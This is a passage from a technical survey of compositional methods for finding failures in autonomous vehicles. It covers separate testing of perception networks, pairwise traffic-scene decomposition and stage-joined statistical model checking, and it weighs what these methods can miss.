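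Mined assumptions also depend on the simulated surroundings. For example, a copy of Apollo violated the assumption that a car stays still while another overtakes it, but the assumption would hold in every run with parked, scripted cars.

### Testing the perception network separately

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to recognise a car ahead. A camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, far too many to search directly. Their method examines the network separately from the rest of the system:

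1. Assume that the network is always right, and use Breach to map the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and make the same map.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with a perfect network and unsafe with a useless one.
4. Generate pictures that match these starts, and find some that the network gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system, with the actual network, on those starts and pictures.

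The pictures varied only in the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The system used the camera for obstacles more than 30 m away and radar for nearer ones. With a network called AlexNet, the car started 45 m from a stationary obstacle at 27 mph and hit it when the obstacle was in the middle of a dim picture. When the researchers moved the obstacle to one side, the car avoided it.

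Other errors were harmless. Starting 50 m away at 28 mph, the car stayed 9.9 m clear even though the network had misclassified the picture. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but the system relies on radar at that distance. Testing the network alone would not have distinguished these errors from harmful ones.

The map from step 3 also shows where a contract for the network matters, since the network needs to be right only for those starts. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could support a proof if a proof tool could handle both simplified systems and another method could cover the starts in between, but they left this to future work. In their experiment, a person also had to define how distances in the simulator correspond to distances in the pictures.

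### Solving a traffic scene in pairs

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, divided a scene by its road users. An automated car turns left at a junction while four other cars approach. If the model is small enough, a program can work backwards from every collision and calculate the probability of a collision from every state. Each car has 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations, but five have about 590 trillion. Corso and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

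1. Solve four small problems, each with the automated car and one other car.
2. Train a network on simulations of the full scene to combine the four estimates, along with a fifth that it learns from scratch. It gives each estimate a weight that depends on the state.
3. Choose disturbances that are likely in themselves and lead to states with a high estimated probability of collision.

Collisions occurred in 22% of the runs guided in this way, compared with 0.11% of ordinary random runs and 3.3% of runs with uniformly random disturbances. The guided failures were also far more probable events than those from uniform disturbances. In one, the last car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the automated car pulled out too early. The 22% excludes the simulations needed for training.

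Corso and colleagues let only one other car do something unexpected in each 0.18 s step, which reduces the possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28 and keeps the search manageable. The search therefore can't find failures that require two cars to deviate in the same step, though cars may deviate one after the other.

### Joining the stages of a drive

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, divided a scenario in time. One car follows another to a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight, with equal probability. The follower has to stay 5 to 15 m behind. Instead of simulating whole drives, they took these steps:

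1. Simulate the approach repeatedly, and record the positions and headings of both cars at the end.
2. Start simulations of the three junction stages from these recorded states.
3. Continue until the average end state of each stage has settled.
4. Multiply the success rate of the approach by the average of the three junction success rates.

The method needed about a quarter as many simulator steps as simulating whole drives and gave similar success rates. For falsification, it found a counterexample in fewer than half as many steps. Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that the combined result has the same statistical error as the results for the individual stages.

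That argument doesn't account for how the stages depend on one another. Suppose one approach in 1,000 ends in a state that always leads to a collision. A sample of 200 approaches misses that state about 82% of the time. Ten thousand junction runs from those 200 states would then give an estimate that looks very precise, but they would never include the collision.

The method also works only for memoryless requirements, such as "keep 5 m apart", which an engineer can check at each moment without knowing what came before. It doesn't work for "don't nearly stop more than once", because a car that nearly stops once in each of two stages passes both stages but violates the requirement over the whole drive.

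*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by carrying the history from one stage to the next. For the rule about stops, the program records whether the car has nearly stopped zero times, once or more than once. If these outcomes have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% in each of two independent stages, multiplying the separate pass rates gives 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The correct pass rate, which counts near-stops across both stages, is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 84%.

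Pomalapally and colleagues also simulate each kind of road section once and reuse the runs. They give more weight to runs whose starting states resemble the end states of the preceding section. They assume the driving program's actions depend only on the current state. The invented car, whose perception counts how long it has seen a pedestrian, would violate this assumption unless the recorded state included the count.

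Watson and colleagues aim to prove an upper bound on the probability of error rather than estimate that probability. Their rules combine scenarios in any order and give a bound even when engineers don't know the exact environment in advance. They applied the rules to models of a taxiing aircraft and a small autonomous racing car. The bounds hold for those models, in which a probabilistic approximation replaces the perception network.

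### What the divisions can hide

A search that tests aircraft only in pairs could miss a failure like the one ACAS X had with three aircraft, because each agreement between two aircraft looks sound on its own.

Corso and colleagues include a fifth estimate for cases like this. The weights add up to one, so the combined estimate can't exceed the highest of the five. If all four pairwise estimates are close to zero, only the fifth can make the combined estimate high. The fifth is learned from full-scene runs, but the current estimate steers those runs, so they may seldom reach a danger that it still rates as unlikely. Corso and colleagues compared their method with other kinds of sampling but not with an undivided calculation, so their experiment doesn't measure what was lost by dividing it.

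Step 3 of compositional falsification can miss failures. In an invented example, a braking system pauses for one second to recheck its sensors whenever the network loses a recognised obstacle. The car travels at 14 m/s and needs 19.6 m to stop. If the network always recognises the obstacle, the car brakes by 30 m at the latest and stops. If it never does, radar triggers the brakes at 30 m and the car also stops. But if the network loses the obstacle at 30 m, the car covers 14 m during the pause and then hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. Because this start is safe under both extreme assumptions, the method discards it and does not test it when it later runs the complete system.

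Dreossi and colleagues note that engineers can skip the map for the always-wrong network and examine every start that is safe with a perfect network. This would keep the start in the example but enlarge the search. They didn't compare either version with an undivided search.

Pomalapally and colleagues did measure the loss. They tested a neural-network driver in MetaDrive on seven combinations of road sections and four requirements, and compared the joined estimates with 1,000 simulations of each complete drive. These are five of the 28 results:

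| Requirement | Road sections | Complete drives that meet it | Joined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one near-stop | Straight, junction, straight | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| At most one near-stop | Curve, straight, junction, straight | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Never slow for more than three steps | Curve, straight, junction, straight | 56.7% | 62.1% |
| Never slow for more than three steps | Curve, junction, straight, junction, curve | 38.2% | 38.2% |
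| Steers hard for three steps in a row at some point | Straight, then curve, junction and roundabout in random order | 31.0% | 42.6% |

Pomalapally and colleagues describe the estimates as accurate except in the last row. They attribute the gap there to a mismatch between the states where one section ends and those where the next starts. Weighting can't fix this if the simulations of the next section never started in the states where the previous one ends.

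The average gap across all 28 results is 3.9 percentage points, and eight gaps are larger than five points. With 1,000 runs on each side, chance would explain gaps of up to about four points. On the first two requirements in the table, with the sections in a fixed order, the joined estimate was higher than the result from complete drives in nine of ten cases, making the driver look safer than it was, and equal in the tenth. But all ten cases reuse the same simulated sections, so one error may explain them all.

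The saving in computation was also smaller than it first appeared. Given 15 minutes each, the joined method came closer to its own 1,000-run result than the complete drives did to theirs, with average errors of 2.9 and 3.9 points, but it had simulated the sections in parallel. With equal computing time, the errors were 3.8 and 3.9 points. The benefit comes from reusing the same sections in many drives. These errors measure only how quickly each method settles on its own result, so a method that settles quickly on a wrong answer would still do well.

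The driver in these tests broke the two safety requirements in up to 65% of drives, so a gap of a few percentage points matters little. For a system that fails once in a million drives, a gap of even 0.01 percentage points would be 100 times the failure rate.
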